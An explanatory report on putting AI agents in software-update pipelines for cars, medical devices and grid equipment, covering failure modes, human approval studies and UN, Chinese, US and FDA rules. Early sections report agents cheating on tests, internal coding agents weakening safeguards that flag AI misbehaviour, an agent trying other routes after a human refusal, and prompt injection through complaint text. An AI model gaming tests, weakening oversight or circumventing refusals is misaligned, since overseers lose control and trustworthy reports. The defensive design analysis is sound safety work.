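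Some agents improve a test result by interfering with the test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids, and notes that the wording of the instructions can affect the rate. Artificial tests may encourage this more than ordinary work does, but agents have also interfered with live systems. EconoTimes, citing OpenAI's October incident report, says that two of the company's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. An agent in an update pipeline should be able to read the tests and thresholds but not change them, and the gate should check that they match the approved copies before it accepts a result.

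Agents can also forget instructions during long tasks, which matters because a fleet can take weeks to update. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access after seeing failures that its tests before deployment had not captured. Among other things, it found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as a task went on. It trained the model to remember better and added a monitor that examines the whole course of the work, not just single actions, and can pause it. An engineer might tell a rollout agent on Monday not to include cars with an older brake unit. If the agent has lost track of that by the third week, those cars get the update. It is safer to put such a restriction in the system that sends out the software, where it doesn't depend on the agent's memory.

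Broad permissions make any of these mistakes worse. If an agent's access covers one package and one batch of 500 cars, and expires after a day, an error can affect at most 500 cars. With a release engineer's full access, the same error could affect a fleet of 500,000.

A limit for each fleet doesn't help if many makers use the same AI model and it misses the same faults everywhere. Suppose ten makers each use an agent to check updates for a certain kind of timing fault, and each agent has a 5 per cent chance of missing it. If the agents err independently, it is almost impossible for all ten to miss the fault. If they run on one model and their errors coincide completely, the chance that all ten miss it is 5 per cent. Real agents would fall between these two cases, because makers give them different instructions, tools and data.

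If several manufacturers use the same model to check updates, its mistakes could undermine the limits that protect power grids. If four inverter makers each update 800 megawatts of equipment in the same week, each update is far below the 3,000 megawatts that continental Europe's fastest reserve can replace. But if the same model approved the same mistaken setting for all four, 3,200 megawatts could switch off together. No maker could see this from its own records, so a grid operator would have to know which updates are under way and which models checked them. For fleets, the danger is still hypothetical. Using a second model to check the first would reduce the danger only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. A maker can measure this by testing both on the same set of past faults.

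### When an attacker controls the agent

An attacker can also trick an agent into doing harm. A rollout agent has to read text from outsiders, such as customers' complaints, dealers' repair tickets and error messages from cars. An attacker can hide false instructions in that text, and a language model doesn't always distinguish the material it is reading from the instructions it should follow. The Amazon case in March shows how much a document can influence an agent even when nobody intends harm.

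The maker can reduce the risk by dividing the work. One agent reads the outside text and can only fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the car model, the software version and the type of fault. A second agent, or a fixed rule, acts on the form and never sees the original text. Someone who plants a false complaint could still make a fault look more common than it is, and perhaps get a rollout paused, but couldn't order the release of new software.

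Attackers who steal an agent's credentials can do whatever its account allows without having to mislead the agent. Their actions may look like the agent's normal work, particularly if it is active day and night. Single-use credentials like Microsoft's limit the damage. Keeping signing keys away from the agent also helps, but only if the signing system independently checks that the package passed its tests. Otherwise, an attacker could use the agent's account to request a genuine signature for malicious software.

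Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism (2026) reports that Binance's investigation found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that this tool, one of Binance's own, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. A carmaker should therefore expect attackers to want control of its release agent, and protect the agent as carefully as the servers that send out updates.

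An attack can also come through a supplier, as one did long before today's AI agents. By September 2019 attackers had broken into the systems of SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software helps organisations manage their networks. In 2020 they added hidden code to Orion updates before SolarWinds signed them, so customers' computers accepted the updates as genuine. SolarWinds told the SEC in December 2020 that fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed an affected version. The attackers then broke into the systems of far fewer customers.

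A short trial would probably not have exposed the malicious SolarWinds code, which could stay inactive for up to two weeks after installation. Testers can expect an ordinary fault to appear whenever the conditions are right, but an attacker can write code that waits until the trial is over. A better defence is to build the same package on two separate systems and compare the results, because an attacker would have to get into both.

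Using an AI agent adds suppliers to the pipeline, including the company that provides the model and the makers of any tools connected to it. An attacker who breaks into one of these suppliers may be able to influence releases at every manufacturer that uses its product. The attacker would have much less influence through an agent that only compares finished packages than through one that writes code, runs the tests and requests the signature.

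## Whether human approval catches bad releases

An obvious safeguard against agents that can miss faults, misreport tests or follow an attacker's instructions is to have a person approve each release. The nine agencies want a human in the loop for safety decisions, and after one of its outages Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. An approver might find a fault that the tests missed, bring knowledge that the agents lack and the tests don't reflect, or take responsibility for the decision.

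### How many faults reviewers find

People who check a machine's work often rely on it too much and discount information that contradicts it, a tendency the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls automation bias.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a related experiment, run before the company changed how Claude Code asks for permission. In it, 1,053 paid testers approved or refused the agent's commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

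An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so counting their refusals too would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no code of their own to protect. Nine of the studies covered by the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias and four did not, but the evidence for it was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work. A brake engineer reviewing software for the company's own cars would therefore probably do better than 13.6 per cent, but these studies don't show how much better.

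A faulty release is also harder to spot than a dangerous command, because it usually looks fine. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers short tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the required checks. Participants knew those checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, and the table shows where the other 43 went wrong.

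| What the participant did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked the code beyond the required test | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by another route |

Most participants put in some effort, but many checked the wrong thing. One program, for example, totalled a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not have revealed the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then have been zero.

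Participants were also usually confident when they had failed, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained. A maker therefore can't count on reviewers to say which of their approvals are doubtful. Time was a better guide, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

### Knowledge that the pipeline lacks

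People have a clearer advantage when a fault depends on something that isn't written in the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments with AI reviewers on small programs, each with one planted bug. Anthropic's Claude found all five textbook errors every time. Other bugs broke a convention of a particular trade. For example, one program scheduled aircraft maintenance only when both flying hours and the number of flights had reached their limits, although either should have been enough. Detection rates for these bugs ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the model and on how obscure the convention was.

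An aircraft mechanic might see the maintenance error at once, but a reviewer without that knowledge could miss it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants caught 82 per cent of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, but only 31 per cent of errors they could catch only by understanding the reporting rules. In the programming study, too, advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden defects, while beginners fixed 17 per cent.

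Whether human approval catches a bad release depends heavily on who the approver is. At the Hatch nuclear plant, a second engineer who knew only the business network could have approved the same update that the first engineer installed. A useful reviewer would have known how the control network would respond.

Such a person can often contribute more before the approval gate. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who anticipate an agent's mistakes, configure it to avoid them and revise its plan before it starts. If a mechanic writes the maintenance rule into a test, the test will apply it to every later release, including those the mechanic doesn't review. At the gate, the person then only needs to supply knowledge that nobody thought to write down or that is too new to be in any test, such as a call that morning from a hospital reporting odd pump behaviour.

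### What approval boards have achieved

Software organisations required formal approval for changes long before AI agents existed. In many, a change advisory board of managers and specialists from outside the development team must approve a change. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, found no evidence that formal outside review is associated with fewer failed changes. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* explains that slow approval leads teams to release less often and in larger batches, which are more likely to fail. DORA recommends review by a colleague during development, backed by automated tests and monitoring, with extra scrutiny for high-risk changes.

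Most of this evidence comes from ordinary business software, so it may not apply to vehicles, medical devices or grid equipment. DORA's *State of DevOps 2018* (2018) finds high performers in highly regulated industries as well as unregulated ones, but a regulated bank can still restore yesterday's software on its own servers. DORA's explanation about batch size probably applies to cars too. Its reliance on quick correction after release applies less well to a car in a basement garage with no signal or a pacemaker that needs a clinic visit to be updated.

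The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) analysed over a million technology changes that regulated financial firms made in 2019. Boards approved more than 90 per cent of the major changes they reviewed, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021). HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) adds that some boards had not rejected any changes.

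A high approval rate is weak evidence against a board. Of all changes, 98.4 per cent caused no incident. Although major changes were twice as likely as standard ones to cause trouble, even a perfect board would probably have approved well over 90 per cent of them. Neither summary gives the share of bad changes that the board stopped, which would be the useful figure.

The FCA also found fewer incidents at firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year, and at firms that released more often. This fits DORA's view that careful control and frequent releases can go together. But the FCA's and DORA's findings are correlations, and well-run firms may simply have careful control, frequent releases and fewer incidents.

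### How approval becomes a formality

Critics of approval gates expect them to weaken as agents do more of the work, partly because agents make so many requests. Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study with software practitioners, warns that users may keep approving requests out of habit, fatigue or a need to get on with their work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weak user review contributed to the damage in 105 of the reports, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking.

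The agent may also write the evidence the approver relies on. Some participants in the programming study asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests. If an agent misunderstands a requirement, its code may pass its tests because both contain the same mistake.

Refusing can also take more work than approving. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. These participants rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so they missed more errors but their overall accuracy didn't fall. For a brake update, fewer false rejections wouldn't make up for more missed errors, because missing a fault can do far more harm than delaying a sound release. Participants only had to type one number to reject a figure, whereas refusing a release can mean missing a launch date and arguing with colleagues.

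### A reviewer's month in numbers

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much workload could matter. A reviewer who works 160 hours a month can spend 16 hours on each of ten releases, or just under ten minutes on each of a thousand. Suppose the reviewer catches 60 per cent of faulty releases at the lower workload but only 10 per cent at the higher one, and that the maker has 1,000 releases a month, 20 of them faulty.

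| Arrangement | Faulty releases a reviewer sees | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer sees all 1,000 | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| One reviewer sees ten chosen at random | 0.2 on average | 0.12 | 19.88 |
| One reviewer sees ten chosen for risk, eight of them faulty | 8 | 4.8 | 15.2 |
| 100 reviewers see ten each | 20 | 12 | 8 |

Showing the reviewer fewer releases helps only if something picks out the risky ones. If s is the share of all faulty releases that reach the reviewer, the reviewer catches 0.6 × s of the total, compared with 0.1 when rushing through every release. The smaller workload is better when s is above one sixth, which here requires at least four of the ten releases to be faulty. An agent could choose the releases, but no reviewer would see a faulty one that the agent rated as safe.

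A maker could also cut its releases to ten by putting 100 changes into each, but this would lose much of the benefit. Besides DORA's evidence on large batches, *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 385 participants accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

### Whether better gates would help

Defenders of human approval reply that companies use it badly. They would require approval at fewer points, give approvers evidence that the agent didn't produce, and make it safe for them to refuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action in a long chain, and proposes that they make decisions at defined points chosen according to risk and reversibility. Anthropic's results favour the automated check, but the company still advises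 people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

Reducing the number of approval requests is technically easy. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic cut Claude Code's requests by 84 per cent by letting the agent act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can do little damage. It is less clear whether people then judge the remaining requests better.

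In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. People who decided on all 18 actions themselves blocked 59.6 per cent of the seven. For a second group, a model approved eight safe actions and left the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked 53.9 per cent of the seven, so the shorter, more relevant list produced no visible improvement.

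A third group wrote rules beforehand and saw 10.9 requests on average. Its blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the first group's. Most of its rules told the assistant to ask, and when the assistant asked about an action beyond its task, people approved two thirds of the time. Yan did not assign all members of this group at random, and a lounge pass is a poor proxy for faulty firmware. Going from 18 requests to 10 is also a much smaller change than going from 1,000 to 10. Still, the results give no reason to assume that a shorter queue is enough for people to catch bad releases.

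Whether human approval catches bad releases may depend on what the person is asked to judge. Claude Code's users reject 3 per cent of requests to run a command, but 39 per cent of the plans it proposes. A plan describes an aim that users can compare with their own. Many of these rejections may reflect taste rather than danger, so the higher rate shows that people engage with plans, but not that they catch more faults. For a vehicle update, the equivalent would be asking an engineer to approve a plan that states which cars get the update, what would stop the rollout and how the cars would return to the old version.

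The case for giving reviewers independent evidence is stronger. Participants in the programming study readily found defects when a failed check pointed to them. But an automated gate can block a release that fails a test without human review. With good independent tests, much of the fault-finding is automated, and people decide what the tests should cover and whether passing them is enough. People will make mistakes in those decisions too, as in the five cases where a participant produced evidence of the defect but misread it.

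None of these experiments tested a protected right to refuse. Beck and colleagues' results suggest that making refusal easier would help more than rewarding accuracy, since a bonus for the most accurate participants had no clear effect. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests, but the agent kept trying other ways. In an update pipeline, a refusal should therefore block the change itself, so that an agent can't resubmit it under a new package name.

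### Responsibility and a test of the gate

Reviewers care about who is responsible for a change. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in *Plausible Is Not Enough*. If some doubt remained, 43.9 per cent said they would block a change written by AI, and 19.4 per cent said they would block one written by a person. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause for 29.3 per cent when AI wrote the change and 14.6 per cent when a person did. However, people may not act as they say they would. In the experiment with 385 participants, the evidence did not show that labelling a revision as the work of AI or of a person affected their decisions.

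Apart from any legal liability, a named approver gives customers and investigators someone to question. Dissanayake and colleagues argue that giving final approval doesn't by itself make a person meaningfully responsible, because people can approve work without understanding it well enough to judge it. An engineer who has ten minutes to review an update, relies on the agent's summary and has no real power to refuse would mostly take the blame for a decision the pipeline had already made.

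*VITAL* (2026), a framework for using AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs testing like any other. A maker could test it by slipping releases with known faults into the review queue, with a separate block to keep them off real machines. This might also keep reviewers alert. In the programming study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the effect may not be real, but if it is, occasional tests would keep reviewers alert only briefly.

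Planting 20 faults would give a rough measurement of how often reviewers catch faulty releases. If they caught 12, their true detection rate would probably be between 36 and 81 per cent. That is precise enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of faulty releases from one who catches 10 per cent.

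## What the law requires for vehicle updates

For most vehicle updates, the law doesn't require a person, rather than an AI agent, to make the decision to release them. The United Nations rules that apply in Europe and many other places, China's national standard and US federal law all put the main duties on the manufacturer, which largely chooses who or what makes that decision.

### Approving the company as well as the car

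In much of the world, a maker can't sell a new vehicle model until a public authority has checked the design, a procedure called type approval. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN's economic commission for Europe (UNECE), extends this procedure to software updates. It covers cars, buses, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles that permit such updates. Countries outside Europe also apply UNECE's vehicle rules. The page *UN Regulation No. 156* on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks such rules, lists 61 parties to the regulation, including Australia.

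A vehicle maker first needs a certificate for its software update management system, meaning its procedures for preparing and delivering updates. The certificate lasts up to three years, and the approval authority can withdraw it if the company stops meeting the rules. Each type of vehicle then needs its own approval. The authority tests a sample vehicle to see whether the maker has implemented the measures it documented. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, describes the assessment in its guidance *Cyber Security and Software Updating* as an audit that includes interviews as well as documents.

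The authority therefore mostly approves how a maker makes decisions, and the maker can then release many updates without asking again. But the maker must report any change that affects the relevance of its certificate, and the authority decides whether to carry out new checks. Replacing an engineer's approval with an agent's would probably be such a change, because it alters the procedure the authority assessed. It is less clear whether the maker would have to report a switch to a newer AI model, but reporting it would be prudent because the agent may behave differently.

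*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/2236* (2022) made the regulation binding in the EU in steps. The European Commission's reason was that an update may affect other approved systems in the vehicle.

| From | Mass-produced vehicles that must comply |
|---|---|
| 6 July 2022 | New types, if the maker sends out updates that affect approved characteristics after registration |
| 7 July 2024 | All new types, and all new vehicles whose maker sends out such updates |
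| 7 July 2026 | All new complete vehicles |
| 7 July 2029 | All new vehicles built in stages, such as a lorry chassis that a second company fits with a body |

These dates apply to new vehicles, so for many years a maker's fleet may include older cars without this approval. An agent that chooses which cars get an update would need to know which rules cover each one.

### What the maker must work out first

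Suppose a maker wants to change how a hybrid car divides braking between its electric motor and its brake pads. Under Regulation 156, the maker must have procedures to:

- identify the cars that should get the update, and confirm that it is compatible with their last known hardware and software
- find any other systems that depend on the one it is changing
- assess whether the update affects a type-approved system, and whether the earlier test results still cover the car
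- assess whether it affects anything else the car needs for safe and continued operation.

If an update changes what the authority approved, the maker may need an extended or new approval. Otherwise, it can release the update under its own procedures. Either way, the maker must record the update's purpose, the systems the update may affect, whether the maker sought approval, and confirmation that the update passed its tests.

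The search for connected systems targets the kind of fault that stopped the Jeeps. The regulation also counts changes to configuration parameters as part of a software update, so a carmaker probably couldn't avoid these checks by treating a file as configuration data, as CrowdStrike did.

The regulation requires "appropriate" processes for testing software but doesn't define how thorough they must be. It doesn't require a staged rollout, so a maker could follow all the procedures and still send an update to every car at once. It also doesn't require a minimum size for the trial group or telemetry on ordinary faults after release.

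The maker first assesses whether an update affects the type approval. If an agent wrongly concludes that the braking change doesn't, the authority may not hear of the change before it reaches vehicles on the road. A fixed rule would be safer, such as sending every package that changes a controller on the list of type-approved systems to an engineer who knows the approval, whatever the agent concludes.

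The regulation uses software identification numbers to connect a car's software with its approvals. Each number relates to one UN regulation. For example, the number for Regulation 79 represents all the software that contributes to the car's approved steering, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*. The maker keeps a register of the software versions that belong to each number, along with checksums or similar data that would reveal an alteration. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port. If the maker doesn't store the numbers on the car, it must declare the software versions to the authority instead.

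The number has to change only when a modification leads to an extended or new approval. It can stay the same after a small steering fix, so an agent planning a rollback should rely on the exact software versions listed in the register.

The World Forum, the UN body that agrees on these rules, adopted a revision of Regulation 156 in November 2025 with no votes against, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Under the interpretation in a later working paper, the revision requires a number for every regulation the maker assesses during an update, unless the maker plans no updates for that system. The paper was written because the requirement was unclear, so an agent that sorts updates by their legal effect would be applying rules that specialists are still interpreting.

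### What has to happen in the car

Under Regulation 156, the maker must be able to tell the user before an over-the-air update what it is for, what it changes, how long it will take and which functions won't work in the meantime. Afterwards, the user must be able to learn whether the update succeeded. The regulation doesn't require the user to agree to the update. Its definition of "user" includes the driver, the owner, and employees of a fleet manager or the manufacturer, so the person notified about a driverless taxi's update may work for the company that runs the service.

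The regulation clearly requires a person in one case, when an over-the-air update needs skilled work to complete it, such as recalibrating a sensor. The update can go ahead only if someone with that skill is present or in control of the process. An agent could book the appointment and prepare the software, but it couldn't replace the technician.

If an update fails or stops partway, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state, which the regulation defines as an operating mode "without an unreasonable level of risk". Before the update starts, the car must have enough power to complete it and for a possible recovery. If driving during the installation might be unsafe, the maker must show how it will prevent the car from being driven.

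The duty to restore the old version covers only updates that fail to install. It doesn't cover an update like Volvo's camera fix, which installed normally and caused trouble only later. A car whose bootloader reverts after a bad start could satisfy the rule even if the maker had no tested way to return a whole fleet to earlier software. A maker that lets an agent release updates also needs a tested way to roll back the fleet, although Regulation 156 doesn't require one.

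### Security rules and the ISO standard

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires a second certified management system, for cyber security. The maker must consider a long list of threats. Some concern updates directly, such as forged software, stolen signing keys and attacks that block a critical fix. Others concern staff who abuse their access to the maker's servers, or people tricked into loading malicious software. An agent with access to the update servers could also abuse that access or be tricked, so the maker would have to include it in the analysis. The maker must also manage risks from suppliers and service providers, which seem to include the company that provides the agent's AI model.

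The list also includes attacks that return a control unit to older software. Regulation 156 requires that a car be able to return to its previous software after a failed update, and Regulation 155 requires the maker to stop attackers from exploiting that ability. A release counter that rises only after the new software passes a trial start can meet both requirements.

Regulation 155 requires carmakers to deal with threats "within a reasonable timeframe". Unlike CISA's directive for federal agencies, it sets no limit in days, so a carmaker that can justify ten more days of testing may take them. Carmakers must also monitor cars already on the road for attacks and weaknesses, and report to the authority at least once a year. This monitoring is for security, so it might miss a fault like Volvo's.

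In the original version of Regulation 156, existing vehicle approvals stay valid when the maker's certificate expires, but under Regulation 155 the authority can withdraw them if the maker's certificate under that regulation expires or is withdrawn. A maker whose agent weakened its security controls would therefore risk losing its vehicle approvals as well as releasing a bad update.

Makers can find engineering detail in the international standard ISO 24089. It covers a company's general practices and individual projects, and applies to suppliers as well as carmakers, according to BSI's *Road vehicles software update engineering*. It also covers the infrastructure that delivers updates, where an agent would do much of its work. The Vehicle Certification Agency calls ISO 24089 the closest standard to Regulation 156. UN guidance on the regulation refers to the standard, but GlobalAutoRegs notes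 that the guidance isn't mandatory. Following the standard can help a maker demonstrate compliance, but the maker still needs the certificate.

Governments are also debating whether the same authority should certify a company and approve its vehicles. Germany proposed this, citing a case in which two different authorities had done so, which made assessment and enforcement difficult. A paper submitted by the UK objected that the change would have huge consequences for makers that work with several authorities. Germany's concern would be greater with an AI agent in the update pipeline, because the authority approving a car might know little about the agent that another authority had accepted.

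### The owner's consent in China

China's mandatory rules are in the Standardization Administration of China's *General Technical Requirements for Software Update of Vehicles* (2024), also known as GB 44496-2024. They have applied since 1 January 2026 to models newly seeking type approval. China amended the standard in 2026.

The 2024 text resembles Regulation 156 in most respects. The maker needs a system for managing updates, must check compatibility and effects on other systems before each release, and must keep records for at least ten years after it stops producing the model. After a failed over-the-air update, the car must promptly return to the previous usable version or enter a safe state. Testers check this by deliberately making an update fail. They also try to start an update with each precondition unmet in turn.

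The biggest difference is that the user must confirm an over-the-air update before it starts. The maker's agent can prepare an update and offer it to a million cars, but it can't install it on its own. This gives owners a choice that the UN rules don't guarantee and, like the clinic visits for the pacemaker update, spreads installations over time. It also leaves dangerous defects unfixed in cars whose owners ignore the message.

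The need for consent could also slow a rollback. The standard defines an update as a move from one version to a "new version", so it is unclear whether returning to the old version counts. If it does, an automatic fix like Jeep's would need each owner's agreement.

Two smaller requirements are that occupants can unlock the doors from inside during an update and that the maker has an emergency procedure for updates that go wrong. An agent could be part of that procedure, but the maker would also need a version that works without the agent.

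The standard also makes it harder for a maker to quietly change how it decides to release updates. Cars with over-the-air updates count as the same type only if, among other things, the relevant content of the maker's update management system hasn't changed. If a maker rewrote its procedures to let an AI agent authorize updates, the authorities might treat later cars as a new type requiring separate approval.

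A maker that meets the standard still has to follow Chinese ministries' filing, approval and recall procedures. It could use a fixed rule to hold each update until any required filing or approval is complete, whether an agent or an engineer tries to release it.

### Recalls in the United States

In the United States, makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and need no approval from NHTSA before selling a car or changing its software. In an update notice for the 2026 Chevrolet Equinox and GMC Terrain, GM lists the electronic brake control module and radar units among the components and describes the update as a required change to help improve the software update and diagnostics process. Under the UN rules, a maker would have to assess and record whether such an update affected the approved braking system.

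Once a maker finds a safety defect, US law requires it to report the defect to NHTSA, notify owners and provide a remedy. A remedy delivered over the air is still part of a recall, as Volvo's brake fix was. Withdrawing a faulty update doesn't end these duties. Jeep filed its recall six days after it began restoring the old software.

NHTSA's *Loss of Drive Power from Over-The-Air Software Update* (2025), the letter acknowledging that recall, sets out what the company still had to do after withdrawing the update within days. It had to describe the remedy in an amended report and show NHTSA a draft of its letter to owners at least five days before mailing it. It couldn't legally sell an affected vehicle until it had fixed that vehicle. It also had to send NHTSA eight quarterly reports followed by three annual ones, covering about five years in total.

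An agent with the power to withdraw updates could cause a maker to fail in these duties. Suppose that one night it detects a rise in brake faults, restores the old software and marks the problem as solved. The cars may be safe by morning, but the company may still have to file a report with NHTSA, and perhaps nobody at the company knows this. Every rollback with a possible safety reason should therefore trigger an alert to the people who decide on recalls.

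An agent could help these people by gathering the evidence, but it shouldn't be able to close the case by deciding that a successful rollback makes a recall unnecessary.

### Whether an agent may release an update

UN Regulations 156 and 155 contain no rules about AI agents, so the answers below about these regulations are inferences from what they require of manufacturers.

| Rules | What needs a person | Who answers for the update | Could an agent release it? |
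|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 | A signed declaration about the company's procedures, and skilled work during some installations | The maker, which can lose its certificate | Probably, if the certified procedures allow it |
| UN Regulation 155 | A similar signed declaration about security | The maker, which can lose its certificate and vehicle approvals | Probably, if the maker has controlled the security risks |
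| China's GB 44496-2024 | The user's confirmation, and skilled work during some installations | The maker | It could probably offer the update once any ministry procedures are complete, but the user must confirm installation |
| US federal safety law | No named person for an ordinary release | The maker, which must recall defective vehicles | Yes |

The declaration under Regulation 156 comes closest to making a named person responsible. On UNECE's model form, a representative of the maker gives their name and position and signs a statement that the necessary procedures "are installed and will be maintained". The signature supports the company's certificate rather than a particular update, so one person could vouch for a process in which an agent later releases hundreds of updates that the signatory never sees. Before signing, that person would have good reason to ask for evidence that the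 process works, such as how many deliberately planted faults it caught.

A manufacturer that has permission to release an update can still be liable for harm the update causes. The EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive and the version now replacing it both make a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product without requiring the injured person to prove negligence. A court would ask whether the car was defective, so the manufacturer would probably gain little by showing that an agent rather than an employee had approved the software.

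## What the law requires for medical devices and grid equipment

Once an authority has accepted a carmaker's procedures, the carmaker can release many updates without asking again. A medical device maker in the United States may need the FDA's permission for a single software change. In the power industry, the main US security standards apply to the companies that run power plants and the grid, regardless of who writes or installs the update.

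### When a software change needs the FDA's clearance

Most moderate-risk devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The maker must judge whether each later software change needs a new 510(k). FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) sets out the questions to ask, in order.

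| Question about the change | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does it only strengthen security, with no other effect on the device? | Probably no new submission |
| Does it only return the device to the specification the FDA last cleared? | Probably no new submission |
| Does it create or alter a risk of serious injury that the cleared device doesn't already control? | Probably a new submission |
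| Does it add or alter a safeguard needed to prevent serious injury? | Probably a new submission |
| Could it significantly affect how well the device does its clinical job? | Probably a new submission |

A fix for a fault like the one in Tandem's insulin pump app may or may not need new clearance, depending on what it changes. Code that only stopped the crashes would probably count as a return to the cleared specification. If engineers also made the app cut its Bluetooth traffic whenever the pump's battery ran low, the maker would probably have to wait for clearance, because that would add a safeguard against serious injury. Even a clear improvement can need a submission, because the test is whether a change could significantly affect safety, for better or worse.

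The FDA wants makers to compare each new version with the one it last cleared. An agent that sorted changes by these questions could easily go wrong by comparing each version with the one just before it. If ten updates each delay an alarm by another 0.2 seconds, none may look important, but together they make the alarm two seconds slower than in the version the FDA cleared.

If a maker's analysis shows that a change could significantly affect safety, the maker must make a submission to the FDA even if test results are good. The maker also can't rely on a fault being rare, because the FDA considers the probability of a software failure impossible to determine with traditional statistics. Where the maker can't estimate the overall probability of harm, it should judge the risk by the severity of the harm alone.

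Pacemakers and other high-risk devices go through a stricter procedure called premarket approval. Their makers generally need the FDA to approve a supplement before making any change that affects safety or effectiveness.

### Security duties for connected devices

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Since March 2023, anyone applying to sell such a device has had to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after sale, and a list of the device's software components. The maker must fix known unacceptable flaws on a regular cycle that it can justify, and critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks "as soon as possible". The section sets no deadline in days, so the maker still has to weigh the risk of delaying a fix against the risk of releasing a faulty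 one.

The FDA's first question lets a maker skip the remaining questions for a security fix, but only if the fix has no other effect on the device. Suppose a patch encrypts the messages between an insulin pump and a phone. If the extra computing shortens the pump's battery life, the maker has to work through the remaining questions. An agent could measure battery life before and after the patch, but someone first has to realize that the patch might affect it.

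### Approving a class of changes in advance

Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device, so a maker that expects to change the device repeatedly can ask for permission once. Changes that would otherwise need a new submission do not need one if they follow the plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains the three parts that a plan should contain for device software that uses AI. The FDA (2025) kept these parts when it reissued the guidance in August 2025.

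One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that follows an intensive-care patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain the AI model so that it gives fewer false alarms. Its plan would contain:

- **A description of modifications.** False alarms must fall significantly, and the share of real emergencies detected must stay within a set margin of the original. The FDA leaves the numbers open, but a maker might start at 95 per cent and accept nothing below 93. The description also covers how often changes will happen, whether all devices will get the same change, and whether people or software will put it into effect.
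- **A modification protocol.** This describes how the maker will collect new data, keep test data separate from training data, retrain the model and decide whether it passes. It also covers how the maker will deliver the update, tell users about it and monitor the devices afterwards.
- **An impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change by itself and of all the changes together, including effects on the device's hardware and other functions.

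If the retrained model meets the criteria, the maker can release it and record the change. If the new model can also predict instability before it starts, the maker can't advertise this ability without a new submission, because the plan doesn't cover it. In the FDA's ventilator example, the maker also needs a new submission, even though the plan lists the change, because it has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol.

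### Whether an agent could release changes under a plan

An agent could probably release changes within the approved limits if the plan gave it that job. The FDA is willing to consider plans in which software applies changes automatically, and suggests that makers set clear boundaries for such changes. It discusses automatic updates to AI models, sometimes while they learn from new data in use, but not an agent in the maker's pipeline that decides when thousands of devices should receive a new version.

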